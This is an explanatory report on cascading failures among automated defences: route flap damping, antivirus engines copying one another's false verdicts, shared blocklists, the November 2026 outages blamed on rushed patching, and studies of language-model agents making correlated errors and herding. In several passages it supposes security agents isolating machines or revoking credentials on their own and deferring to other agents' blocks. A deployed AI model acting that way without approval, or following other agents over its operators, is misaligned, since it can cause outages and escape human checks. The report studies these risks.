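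Mao and colleagues had proposed a way to tell a search for a new route from real flapping. Each router would attach a note of how strongly it preferred the route it was announcing. A neighbour that received a series of steadily less preferred routes could treat them as a search and leave the score unchanged. In their simulations, the method eliminated false suppression and still caught routes that really flapped, after at most eight extra messages. Yet by 2006, Smith and Panigl had found no demand for it from operators and no work on it by router makers. One reason may be that the notes are useful only if neighbours send them, whereas an operator can raise a threshold alone.

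Networks were slow to adopt even this simple fix. In 2020 Gray and colleagues repeatedly announced and withdrew test prefixes from seven sites and looked for the delays that damping causes. At least 9 per cent of the networks they measured still used damping, most with the old default settings. Randy Bush (2026), who worked on that study, was still citing the figure on an operators' mailing list in March. The 2013 recommendations had left the choice of defaults to router makers, with a note that a change might surprise operators who relied on them.

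For malformed messages, the repair was a smaller reaction to the same fault. Chen, Scudder and colleagues (2015), in *Revised Error Handling for BGP UPDATE Messages*, the standard usually known as RFC 7606, set out four possible responses, from strongest to weakest:

1. Close the session.
2. Ignore all further routes of the same address type from that neighbour.
3. Treat the routes in the message as withdrawn.
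4. Discard the faulty attribute and keep the routes.

The standard replaced most closures with the third response, treating the route as withdrawn, and allows the fourth only when the attribute has no effect on the choice of route. If a message about one prefix is malformed, the router now loses that route and keeps the other million. It can't ignore the message, because it might then keep using an older route to the same prefix that no longer works. Treating a route as withdrawn can still make a destination unreachable, and inside a single network it can send traffic in loops. Chen and colleagues judged this less harmful than closing sessions.

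A router must still close the session if it cannot work out which prefixes the message concerns. The October 2025 draft *NLRI Error handling* (Decraene and Scudder, 2025) proposes milder handling for some of these cases too.

Adoption of the standard has been uneven. On 7 October 2025 another malformed attribute circulated, this one from a feature meant to stop networks from passing routes to the wrong neighbours. Its stated length was 1,024 bytes instead of 4. IX Australia's *[OUTAGE] NSW-IX* (2025) records that the exchange's servers relayed the route and members' routers closed their sessions. Epstein's *Some v6 Peering Sessions down with FL-IX and CIX-ATL route servers* (2025) reports that the closed sessions at exchanges in Florida and Atlanta all appeared to involve Juniper routers. In May, Juniper routers had stayed connected and passed the earlier fault on. Qrator's *The case of mysterious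 BGP session resets*, which describes the same kind of fault as October's, found that some routers corrected the attribute, some forwarded it unchanged and some closed the session. Others probably dropped the route, as the standard requires.

A security agent could apply the same principle by rejecting one suspicious file from a partner while keeping the connection open. That would be riskier for the agent than for a router. A malformed route is usually an accident and is little evidence of problems with the neighbour's other routes, but a malicious file may mean an intruder controls the partner's system and will send more.

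## Antivirus companies copying one another's verdicts

Routers can check routing messages against a published standard, but no such standard determines whether a file is malicious. Antivirus companies therefore also look at their competitors' verdicts, and they may treat a mistaken verdict as evidence.

### Many verdicts on one file

VirusTotal, a scanning service owned by Google, collects these verdicts in one place. According to *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025), it first checks whether it has already scanned an identical file. If not, it sends the file to 71 outside security companies and returns their verdicts. Each verdict comes from an engine, the part of a security product that decides whether a file is harmful. The user sees how many engines detected the file as malicious, such as 34 out of 72 in an example from *MH-1M* (2025).

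Companies have good reason to look at these counts, because by 2010 an antivirus laboratory could receive tens of thousands of files a day, too many for people to examine. If ten competitors call a file a Trojan downloader, a program that secretly fetches other malware, an analyst at least knows where to start.

Another, worse reason for copying was that matching other companies' wrong verdicts could raise a product's test score, according to *On the way to better testing*, an article on Securelist, the research blog of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. Magazines compared products on hundreds of thousands of files but could verify only some of them, so they classified the rest partly by what other scanners had detected. If ten products wrongly flagged a clean file, a product that correctly let it through lost marks.

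### Kaspersky's harmless files

To demonstrate the problem, Kaspersky created 20 harmless programs and made its own product falsely flag ten of them as malicious. It then uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal repeatedly over several days. After ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging the same ten programs. Kaspersky presented the results to journalists in Moscow in January 2010 and published its account around the start of February.

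Kaspersky had a stake in the result because it competed with the companies it tested and wanted magazines to change their tests. Its account was still fairly careful, and it acknowledged that some detections probably came from aggressive heuristics, which are rules that flag a file because it resembles known malware. The ten programs without false detections could have shown how often this happened, but Kaspersky did not report how other products had judged them. The figure of 14 companies was also a maximum. ESET, a rival company, objected in WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) that several companies had flagged only one or two of the files, and that at least one had merely called them suspicious. Five years later, a Reuters story in the Lincoln Daily News said the 14 companies had "blindly followed" Kaspersky, which is more than the experiment established.

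A German computer magazine had run a similar test the year before. At its request, Kaspersky added a false detection for one clean file, and some months later more than 20 scanners on VirusTotal flagged the file. Despite their quarrel, analysts from Kaspersky and ESET then issued a joint statement, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, which called false alarms that spread between companies a major issue. They did not blame VirusTotal, whose operators had never recommended it as a substitute for checking files.

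This copying is an interaction cascade, because the later companies would not have flagged the file if the first had not. It also resembles an informational cascade, except that some companies may have had no evidence of their own to ignore. The experiment cannot show whether all 14 companies copied Kaspersky directly, or a few did and the others copied them.

### Which engines follow which

Researchers with no product to sell later measured these relationships on a larger scale. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) followed 14,423 Windows programs that users first submitted to VirusTotal on 31 August 2018. About half had at least one detection on the first day. The researchers had VirusTotal rescan every file daily for 13 months and recorded the verdicts of 65 engines.

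Verdicts changed often, and over half of the changes were reversed the next day. A rule that treated a file as malicious if at least one engine flagged it gave different answers on different days for 42 per cent of the files. A rule that required two engines did so for only 3 per cent. Yet 50 of 93 earlier research papers that explained how they used VirusTotal relied on a single detection.

Sixteen engines fell into five groups whose members had almost identical records. In the largest group, any two of the six engines gave nearly the same sequence of verdicts on about 98 per cent of the files. Agreement was easy on more than a third of the files, because no engine ever gave them a lasting detection. Three of the groups also had ordinary explanations. For example, Avast and AVG had merged, and ZoneAlarm used Kaspersky's engine. But another group included engines from Microsoft, McAfee and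 Cyren, which were separate companies.

Zhu and colleagues looked for engines that followed others by counting how often one engine changed its verdict on a file within seven days after another made the same change. If engine A newly flags 100 files and engine B flags 40 of them within the next week, A's influence on B is 0.4. Four engines (AegisLab, Arcabit, Comodo and F-Secure) tended to follow many of the others, but no engine strongly influenced all the rest.

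The same method suggests why a false alarm can persist. Engines tended to withdraw a detection soon after others withdrew theirs, but an engine that had called the file harmless all along had little influence on the rest. A company that is right from the start may therefore do less to correct other companies' error than one that makes the mistake and then retracts it.

An engine that follows another's verdicts may not be copying them. Zhu and colleagues point out that both may rely on the same outside blacklist, with one slower to react. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (Joyce, Raff and Nicholas, 2022) examined 25 million VirusTotal reports from 2006 to 2016. It found that direct links between companies, including copying, licensing and common ownership, explained less of the agreement between engines than researchers had assumed,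 and that relationships between engines changed quickly. The data included only one scan of each file, so the study could measure agreement but not which engine had reached its verdict first.

Engines can also make the same mistake independently, much as funds in 2007 had separately built similar portfolios. In *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) wrapped WinRAR, a popular file-compression program, in a packer, which compresses and encrypts a program. Between 31 and 40 of VirusTotal's 72 engines flagged the result, apparently because of the packer. Zhu and colleagues had found the same weakness when they disguised the code of harmless programs. Only about a quarter of the engines made no mistakes on those programs, though the engines raised almost no false alarms on 156 ordinary harmless ones.

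### What ten agreeing engines are worth

When antivirus engines copy one another or share a source, counting their verdicts as independent overstates the evidence. Suppose 100 of 10,000 files are malicious, and an engine flags 90 per cent of the malicious files and 5 per cent of the harmless ones.

| Engines that all flag a file | Malicious files flagged | Harmless files flagged | Chance that a flagged file is malicious |
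|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Two, independent | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| Three, independent | 73 | 1 | 98% |
| Ten, independent | 35 | Practically none | Almost 100% |
| Ten that repeat one source | 90 | 495 | 15% |

If ten antivirus engines repeat a verdict from one source, they provide only as much evidence as a single verdict. An automated responder that treats them as independent would be almost certain of an attack when the file is probably harmless.

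Real copying is usually partial. Suppose a second engine copies the first half of the time and otherwise judges for itself. When the first engine flags a malicious file, the second agrees 95 per cent of the time. When the first wrongly flags a harmless file, the second agrees 52.5 per cent of the time, instead of 5 per cent. Its agreement raises the chance that the file is malicious from 15 to only 25 per cent, whereas an independent engine's agreement would raise it to 77 per cent. If nine engines all copied the first in this way and all ten flagged the file, the chance would still be about 97 per cent. Partial copying therefore does the most damage when a responder acts on two or three detections.

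Even a high threshold can fail when products share an engine. *MH-1M* suggests that a file with eight or more detections is far more likely to be malicious than one with one or two. But *MalDICT* (2023) identified 11 products that used the BitDefender engine to varying degrees, often alongside their own technology. If most of them relied on it for a particular harmless file, one mistake by BitDefender could push that file past the threshold of eight.

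One remedy is to count matching answers from related products as a single vote, as the tool *ClarAVy* (2025) does when identifying which family a piece of malware belongs to. This requires a list of related products, which Joyce and colleagues' results suggest would soon go out of date. Matching answers from security agents built on the same language model would also need to be counted as a single vote.

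Scanners that use different methods have the opposite problem of agreeing too rarely. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared VirusTotal with two other kinds of scanner on 67,453 add-ons for AI agents. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them, but all three flagged only 468. The scanners were partly looking for different things, from malware in bundled code to general signs of risk. Agreement among them is more informative than agreement among related engines, but a responder that acted only when all three agreed would miss many real threats.

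### Shared lists of addresses and domains

Defenders also share lists of suspicious network addresses and domain names. Firewalls and DNS services can automatically block everything on these lists, so an address or domain listed by mistake can be blocked without anyone checking it.

Reliable error rates are scarce because someone has to check the entries by hand. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Digital Hygiene using Historical DNS Data* (2021) examined a list of more than 300,000 domains, mostly from free sources of threat information. Most of the domains were benign, and at least several appeared to be outright mistakes. A normally harmless domain can also end up on such a list because an attacker briefly misused it.

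*DomainHarvester* (2024) reports that engines on VirusTotal flagged 558 domains on a list of the 10,000 most popular, or 5.6 per cent. Popular sites can carry malware, so this is not an error rate. When a single detection counted as malicious, domains flagged only by three particular engines made up over 80 per cent of the false alarms. Most of the false alarms had evidently not spread to the other engines.

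Threat lists often have much less in common than they would if suppliers copied one another wholesale. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) compared three free blocklists with the domains that users of a research and education network looked up during one week in June 2025. Among the domains that matched a list, one pair of lists shared 27, another pair shared three and the last pair shared none. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) cites a comparison of two leading commercial suppliers' information on 22 groups of attackers, which found little or no overlap.

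Some copying may still happen after a delay. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found that two phishing lists, PhishTank and OpenPhish, typically added a domain about four days after a third list, APWG, had detected it. The delay could reflect copying or slower independent discovery.

Other lists reuse entries by design. Mastodon is a social network of separately run servers, whose administrators can block other servers. One shared blocklist, described in *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (2025), includes any server that appears on at least 15 of 27 other lists. Its maintainers do not name those lists, so an administrator cannot tell whether 15 communities each judged the server independently or a few did and the others copied them. Tools can automatically update an administrator's own blocks from such lists.

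Galloway and colleagues traced how quickly information spreads once a security company has it. They submitted harmless programs that imitated simple malware to 30 security services. Each program contacted a unique web address when it ran, which let the researchers see who had received the program or the address. Twenty services analysed the programs, but only five passed on what they found. Four hubs handled much of the redistribution. In an example from their conference slides, the first service ran the program within a minute and a second had it after about ten minutes.

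The researchers used nine domains in three experiments, and all nine were eventually blocked or suspended. DNS services blocked four between one hour and two days after submission. The registrar, which had sold the domains, suspended six after 8 to 11 days. It said it suspended one of these because the domain was on another organisation's blocklist, so one organisation's action directly triggered another's.

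A web address could be blocked or suspended without broad agreement among antivirus engines. On average, about 27 engines flagged the program itself, but only about one flagged its domain. The number of engines that flagged a web address had no significant relationship with whether anyone blocked or suspended it. A listing at the right hub may matter more than the number of companies that agree. The programs had been built to look malicious, so these verdicts were not clearly false alarms. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how fast a verdict spreads than of how often companies spread an error.

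### From a false verdict to an outage

A false verdict does little harm if nobody uses the file. Kaspersky's test programs were useless by design, as the company said in a later statement quoted in *Kaspersky accused of creating fake malware to trip up competitors*. Many detections on VirusTotal may also never reach customers. Zhu and colleagues compared 36 VirusTotal engines with the desktop versions of the same products and found that 26 of the desktop versions were more precise, meaning a larger share of their detections were correct.

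Some errors get through. In a diary entry for the security training organisation SANS, Ullrich recounts how a developer submitted a legitimate program to VirusTotal. Other major antivirus companies then classified it as malicious, and after their next updates the security software on the developer's own network began to quarantine it. Attackers can also exploit the copying. IT Pro's *Kaspersky allegations* reports that in 2012 and 2013 an unknown party deliberately caused several products, including Kaspersky's, to flag legitimate files.

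Even then, the damage spreads differently from a surge of blocked traffic. Quarantining a program affects the people who need it, but it does not usually push work onto another company or make that company's systems appear to be under attack. The error becomes an outage if the file is part of software many organisations run, or if the listed domain belongs to a service they depend on. A false verdict on such a file would probably draw complaints quickly, and companies could withdraw it before all their competitors had copied it.

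The delays also help, because they leave time for someone to check the file. The false detections in Kaspersky's experiment had ten days to spread, and those in the magazine's test had months. A security agent that isolates a machine after the tenth detection could act within seconds, but the ten detections might still take days to accumulate. Domain blocks leave less time, since the fastest in Galloway and colleagues' experiments came within an hour.

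## November 2026: outages blamed on hurried security patching

Defenders can also cause outages by rushing to respond to a correct warning. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, failures in the United States disrupted email, air travel, banking and a classified government network. Bank executives and officials reportedly told Congress that AI tools had found so many security flaws that organisations were installing more patches at once than their systems could handle. The two largest of the five main outages had other causes, and the published evidence clearly supports this explanation for only one, at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency.

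| Outage | Began | Lasted | Stated cause | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | Thursday 12 November | 23 hours 50 minutes | A hidden software defect that appeared under heavy load | Explained |
| US air traffic | Friday 13 November | About 4 hours 45 minutes | A flood of messages after a router installation | Partly explained |
| JPMorgan Chase | Monday 16 November | Part of the day | A software bug in the bank's own hardware systems | Partly explained |
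| United Airlines | Monday 16 November | About 1.5 hours | None given | Unexplained |
| NSA internal network | Tuesday 17 November | Unconfirmed; apparently over by 20 November | A patch for flaws in PHP, a programming language | Partly explained |

Other services failed in the same week. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine incidents, including one at Workday, whose software handles payroll and staff records. Programs at Workday's disaster recovery site, which takes over if the main site fails, unexpectedly wrote to the live databases and left the data inconsistent. Apple blamed an internal update for its outage on 17 November but did not describe the update.

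### Microsoft's overloaded gateways

Microsoft's outage is the best explained because the company completed a final report on 20 November. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a Windows defect that made the gateway servers connecting users to Exchange Online, its email service, stop responding under heavy load. The load was heavy on 12 November because planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the chat and meeting service Teams had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. When servers stopped responding, the system automatically redistributed traffic.

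EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026) reports from Microsoft's preliminary review that nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's capacity was unavailable before the outage, and that more than 80 per cent of its servers were unresponsive at the worst point. Microsoft had first deployed the defective software in July, so it had run for about four months without causing an outage of this kind.

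Suppose 100 servers share the traffic equally. With 14 out of service, each of the others carries 16 per cent more than usual, even before the Teams traffic arrives. If another 26 freeze, the remaining 60 each carry 67 per cent more than usual. The load made servers freeze, so redistributing it pushed the rest towards the same failure. Greenbaum (2026), in *We Now Know What Really Caused Microsoft's Massive November Outage*, also describes failures cascading across groups of servers.

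This was an interaction cascade inside one company, much like the AWS failover in October 2025. Hurried patching played at most a small part. The planned maintenance may have included security patches, but Microsoft mentions none in its summary and says its systems would have coped with all three conditions together if the defect had not been there.

### A router in Arkansas

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, says its failure began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern Time on 13 November. FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* calls the order that kept planes on the ground a precaution. Radar and communications had become unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights. Traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m., according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026).

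Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, gave the fullest account in testimony to Congress on 1 December, according to an Associated Press report carried in Great Bend Post's *Kan. Congresswoman grills FAA boss on nationwide groundstop* (2026). Technicians had tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. On 13 November a technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, had trouble configuring the device but, in Bedford's words, "ultimately forced it through", unaware that the fibre-optic line had a fault. The installation set off a flood of messages over a backup copper line, and older routers elsewhere could not handle them. The network was receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds.

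The companies involved dispute this account. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which it says the switch from copper to fibre made worse. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns Juniper, the maker of the new device, says the device worked as the installer had configured it. L3Harris says it has asked "the router manufacturer" for a software change, while HPE says nobody has asked it for one. Both could be right if the request went to Cisco, which made the older routers and has not commented. Sheldon Jacobson, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, expects lawsuits and thinks nobody has an interest in saying what really happened. EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) cites an unnamed person who told the Washington Post that investigators had not reached a final conclusion.

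All the parties describe the work as an equipment upgrade, and none mentions a security patch. It was part of a long programme to replace copper wires, in which technicians had installed the same kind of device at least 68 times without trouble. The failed attempt three weeks earlier also makes a sudden rush an unlikely cause.

Although software produced the flood, people made the main decisions. The technician went ahead with the installation, officials grounded the flights, and L3Harris stabilised the network by blocking two sites, El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. The FAA then switched off the function responsible on more than 60 other Juniper devices. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, criticised L3Harris for taking so long to find the source. He later told Congress that his department had to watch its contractors more closely, according to Scripps News' *Duffy says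 better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026). The failure disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days, according to *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

### The banks, United and the NSA

JPMorgan Chase blamed its delays on 16 November on "a software bug in on-premise hardware systems" and said it had no evidence of a cyberattack. Processing returned to normal later that day. U.S. Bank said its own systems were not directly affected, but that payments involving another institution could be late. Its customers had to wait for the other bank to process their payments, and U.S. Bank's software had not reacted to JPMorgan's problem.

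According to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), Bank of America and Wells Fargo also had outages that week. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Forlini that botched patches were linked to "banking outages" as well as to the NSA's. JPMorgan's statement neither confirms nor contradicts this, because security patches and other updates can both introduce bugs.

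United's outage affected the applications pilots use for messages and for the aircraft's final weight, which they need before take-off. Hochstein found no published cause.

The NSA said only that some internal systems had suffered "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the problem to patching work on PHP, which many websites run on. *NSA Reports Internal Systems Degraded During Scheduled Maintenance* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that reports differed on whether the classified network was down or working intermittently. By 20 November the network appeared to be working again, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

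Clayton's account and the NSA's could both be true, because routine maintenance often consists of installing patches. But PHP's developers had released emergency fixes on 21 October, nearly four weeks earlier. Either this part of the NSA's work was not especially hurried, or its staff had so many patches to install that an urgent one had to wait. Neither Clayton nor the agency has explained how a patch for website software disrupted an internal network.

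### The explanation given to Congress

The public learned of the patching claim second-hand, through a Washington Sun report that bank chief executives and the NSA had made it to Congress. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) repeats that report's quote from a congressional official: "They're trying to push through a lot of patches all at once". Warner said publicly that AI was creating pressure to patch many flaws immediately. Clayton's version covered upgrades to outdated systems as well as patches.

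There is good evidence that the workload had grown. Anthropic said its Mythos model had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in existing software. Forlini reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to fix flaws the model exposed, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told her that staff do not always have time to test updates fully, because attackers can exploit a known flaw while defenders are still testing the fix.

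The simpler of two ways that more patches could cause more outages is that some patches are faulty. Suppose one patch in 10,000 causes a serious outage. If 200 large organisations each install 50 patches a month, they can expect one such outage a month in total. If each installs 500, they can expect ten. If rushed testing also doubles the failure rate, they can expect twenty. A week with several outages would then be unsurprising, even if none of them caused another.

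Patching can also cause outages by reducing capacity. Servers often have to restart after a patch, and if many restart together, the rest may be overloaded. The congressional official's remark that organisations were installing more patches than "the system was designed for" could refer to either faulty patches or lost capacity. Better testing would catch faulty patches, while a staggered schedule would preserve capacity.

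Hochstein pointed out on 18 November that the NSA's outage was the only one that reporting explicitly tied to patching work. The objection is stronger now, because neither Microsoft's final report nor Bedford's testimony, both of which came later, supports the patching explanation. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, was more careful than most when he blamed a deluge of patches for "some of the recent outages", but he did not say which.

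### Suspicions of an attack

On 17 November Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said he was 98 per cent certain that the outages were not a cyberattack. He blamed new technology running on top of very old computer systems, an explanation that fits the FAA's failure better than Microsoft's. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, said the government had "zero evidence" of hostile involvement and that the incidents had different causes (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*, Associated Press).

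Mullin's figure was a statement of confidence rather than a calculation, and both men spoke before investigators had finished. But all accounts since then have pointed to internal faults. The opposing theories have much less evidence. A headline on Fortune's website said the White House was starting to admit that bank accounts and airline tickets were "under attack from rogue AI", but AI's documented role was to find flaws that people then hurried to fix. Viral videos linked the outages to Iranian sabotage of supermarket freezers in Europe, but Grech (2026) found in *Six Days in November* that none of the commentators who alleged an attack had produced evidence.

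The suspicion was still understandable. A router that makes 200 connection attempts a second looks much like a denial-of-service attack. Real attacks also took place that week, including one on 16 November, when an intruder added malicious code to some customers' projects at the software company Optimizely. McMillan (2026), in *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel*, argues that AI has made it hard to tell threats from the constant updates meant to remedy them. He describes how Iain Mulholland, the chief information security officer at Salesforce, told a friend to "calm down and carry on" when she asked whether she needed to change all her passwords.

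She could ask an expert before acting, whereas a security agent might have revoked credentials straight away.

### One cause, several causes or a chain

Most of these outages would probably have happened without the others. The technician in Arkansas would still have installed the router on Friday if Microsoft's gateways had worked normally the day before, and the NSA would still have carried out its scheduled maintenance on Tuesday if planes had flown as usual on Friday. None of the organisations that gave a cause described its outage as a reaction to somebody else's patch, block or failure.

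So there is no evidence of an interaction cascade between organisations. For Microsoft and the FAA, whose failures investigators have examined closely, that is some reason to think none occurred. It is little reason for United, which gave no cause, and only slightly more for the banks. An organisation may also be slow to recognise that another organisation's automated defence caused its problems.

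If the patching explanation were right, the week's outages would be a common-cause failure, in which many organisations rushed to patch because they had heard the same news about AI and software flaws. That may be true of the NSA and some of the banks. The Microsoft and FAA outages look more like separate failures that happened close together by chance, each cascading within its own network. The week therefore had at least two kinds of failure, and press coverage that counted the outages as one event made them look more connected than they were.

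### The October emergency in PHP

A month earlier, the flaws behind the NSA's patch had prompted a clearer case of many defenders reacting to one signal. Security researchers who used OpenAI and Google models in their audits had found two critical flaws in PHP, which an estimated 70 per cent of websites use. PHP released fixes on 21 October, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before sites were repaired. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

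The flaws behind their alarm were real. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, though SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. It is hard to say whether the restrictions were excessive, since the quick response may be one reason so little happened.

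This too was mainly a common-cause failure, if a deliberate precaution counts as a failure. Each organisation could learn of the flaws independently and would have had reason to act even if the others had stayed open. Some may have taken the BBC's decision as a sign that the danger was serious, which would make the restrictions partly an informational cascade, but there is no evidence either way. The restrictions also gave other organisations' software little to react to. Readers who cannot open one news site may visit another, but this shift in traffic is small compared with a payments company's failover.

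People probably made most of the decisions in both months. AI models helped find the flaws, but managers would normally make the decision to limit access to the BBC's website, and software would only enforce it. In November, software spread the problems inside Microsoft and the FAA, but staff and contractors did most of the patching that officials described. No published account attributes any of these outages to a security agent that acted without approval.

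Human involvement also spread the patching over time. The NSA's trouble came almost four weeks after the PHP fixes. An organisation that waits that long can learn from others' mistakes, though it remains open to attack while it waits. If security agents installed every patch within minutes of its release, a faulty one could disable many organisations before the first could warn the rest.

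## What experiments show about language-model agents acting together

Language models made few, if any, of the decisions behind the November outages. As security agents take over more decisions of this kind, the danger of a chain reaction will depend partly on whether they amplify one another's mistakes more than fixed rules do. Researchers have mostly compared language models with one another or with people, so their experiments give only indirect evidence of how agents compare with fixed rules.

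### Surveys and theory

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that a few models could make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents. If those agents all respond to the same signals, they could all try to buy or sell at once. According to the survey, most of the evidence on unstable dynamics comes from small, abstract games between simple learning programs. A program that learns alone by trial and error can reliably find the best strategy, but several that learn against one another may cycle through strategies without settling on one. Other experiments of this kind have produced chaos, though the survey's contributors knew of no example among the most advanced AI systems of early 2025.

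*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* claims more generally that individually safe agents can combine into an unsafe system. The two booksellers' programs show that this can happen even when each program uses only one line of arithmetic. But the paper aims to anticipate threats, which it describes as not yet widely observed.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, is the most practical of these surveys. It sorts deployments by who can control them. One organisation may govern every agent, as AWS governed its own automation. Several organisations may share agreed rules, as stock exchanges do. In an open environment, nobody has central authority, and Reid and colleagues expect failures to appear across whole populations of agents. Internet routing is the earlier case closest to an open environment,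 and security agents at unconnected companies would mostly operate in one too.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model this risk mathematically. If many agents use one model, its faults set a minimum for their worst joint losses, and adding more such agents does not lower that minimum. Harm also grows if agents defer to one another. In a simple version of this idea, an agent wrongly isolates a machine 2 per cent of the time when it sees no other agent do so, and that rate rises by *d* percentage points for every percentage point of other agents that do the same. The average error rate then settles at 2 / (1 − *d*) per cent, which is 4 per cent if *d* is 0.5 and 20 per cent if *d* is 0.9. Nagaraj and Lee add that deference may rise under stress. Their own numbers are only illustrative, and they leave measurement as an open problem.

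### Different models, similar mistakes

Using models from several companies protects against a shared fault only if the models fail on different cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even those with different designs from different companies.

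*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average, an even higher figure.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models and found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all of them got wrong. All 37 chose the same answer on one question, and 36 did on six others. Some of this agreement came from flawed questions rather than model error.

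The percentages also don't transfer directly to security. An agent can often only block or not block, and then two agents that are both wrong have made the same mistake. It matters more whether they are wrong about the same events. The test on Colombian law gives some evidence that they would be. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting could not show which one.

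Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who used models to rank job applicants and each interviewed their top quarter. With 20 employers deciding independently, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a model picked at random, about 20 per cent got none. Some of them were presumably unsuitable for the job, so error doesn't explain the whole gap. A payments company whose traffic looked suspicious could have a similar problem finding a new cloud provider, because the features that made one provider's agent refuse it might make the others refuse it too.

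A second model is also a weaker check on the first than it seems. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the answers of others, and found that each judge scored less accurate models too highly because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. If a company has one model propose a response action and another approve it, the second model would catch some mistakes but would tend to miss the ones both models make.

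Systems that follow fixed rules can be as alike as language models. Cisco's default settings for route flap damping, for example, suppressed healthy routes wherever operators had left them unchanged. But operators could at least read those settings and compare them with a neighbour's. Two language models from different makers can look like a diverse defence until both fail on the same unusual case.

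### Following the crowd

Imitation can cause a cascade, but similar errors alone do not. Two sets of experiments gave conflicting results on how readily language models imitate.

Hansen and Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve system, tested four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). They repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals and published in 2009. In the experiment, a share is worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances, and its price starts at 50. Each trader can see what earlier traders did and receives a private signal of the share's value that is right 70 per cent of the time.

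In the simpler version, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so traders should always follow their private signal. The models did so in 61 per cent of decisions and the professionals in 46 per cent. The models made the same trade whatever their signal in 9 per cent of decisions, compared with 19 per cent for the professionals. When the models did this, they always traded against the majority.

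In the other version, copying earlier trades can be profitable. There is only a 15 per cent chance that any news has arrived. Traders with a signal can tell that it has, but the program that sets the price cannot, so the price moves too slowly and does not reflect all the information in earlier trades. Hansen and Lee (2026) presented fuller results for this version at a conference in June, including a test in which they told the models how to make the most profitable decisions.

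| Decision | Professionals | Models | Models with guidance on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought on a good signal and sold on a bad one | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Made the same trade whatever the signal | 12.0% | 0% | 59.5% |
| Made the same trade and followed the majority | 6.2% | 0% | 47.4% |

The third row is part of the second. Without guidance, the models ignored useful evidence. In one session, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price stood at 62. Claude 3.7 calculated that the share was worth 70 if its signal was white and 30 if it was blue, so it would buy on white and sell on blue. But most of the earlier buyers had probably seen white signals. Given their trades, the share was worth 96 with a white signal and 83 with a blue one, so the best decision was to buy either way.

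Guidance raised the models' average expected profit almost fourfold and made them follow the majority in nearly half of their decisions. These later figures do not support the 2025 paper's description of guided models as still reluctant to herd. A security team would have similar reasons to tell its agent to take other companies' blocks seriously, since those blocks often indicate a real attack. The low rate of imitation in the original test may therefore not last once companies adapt the models for security work.

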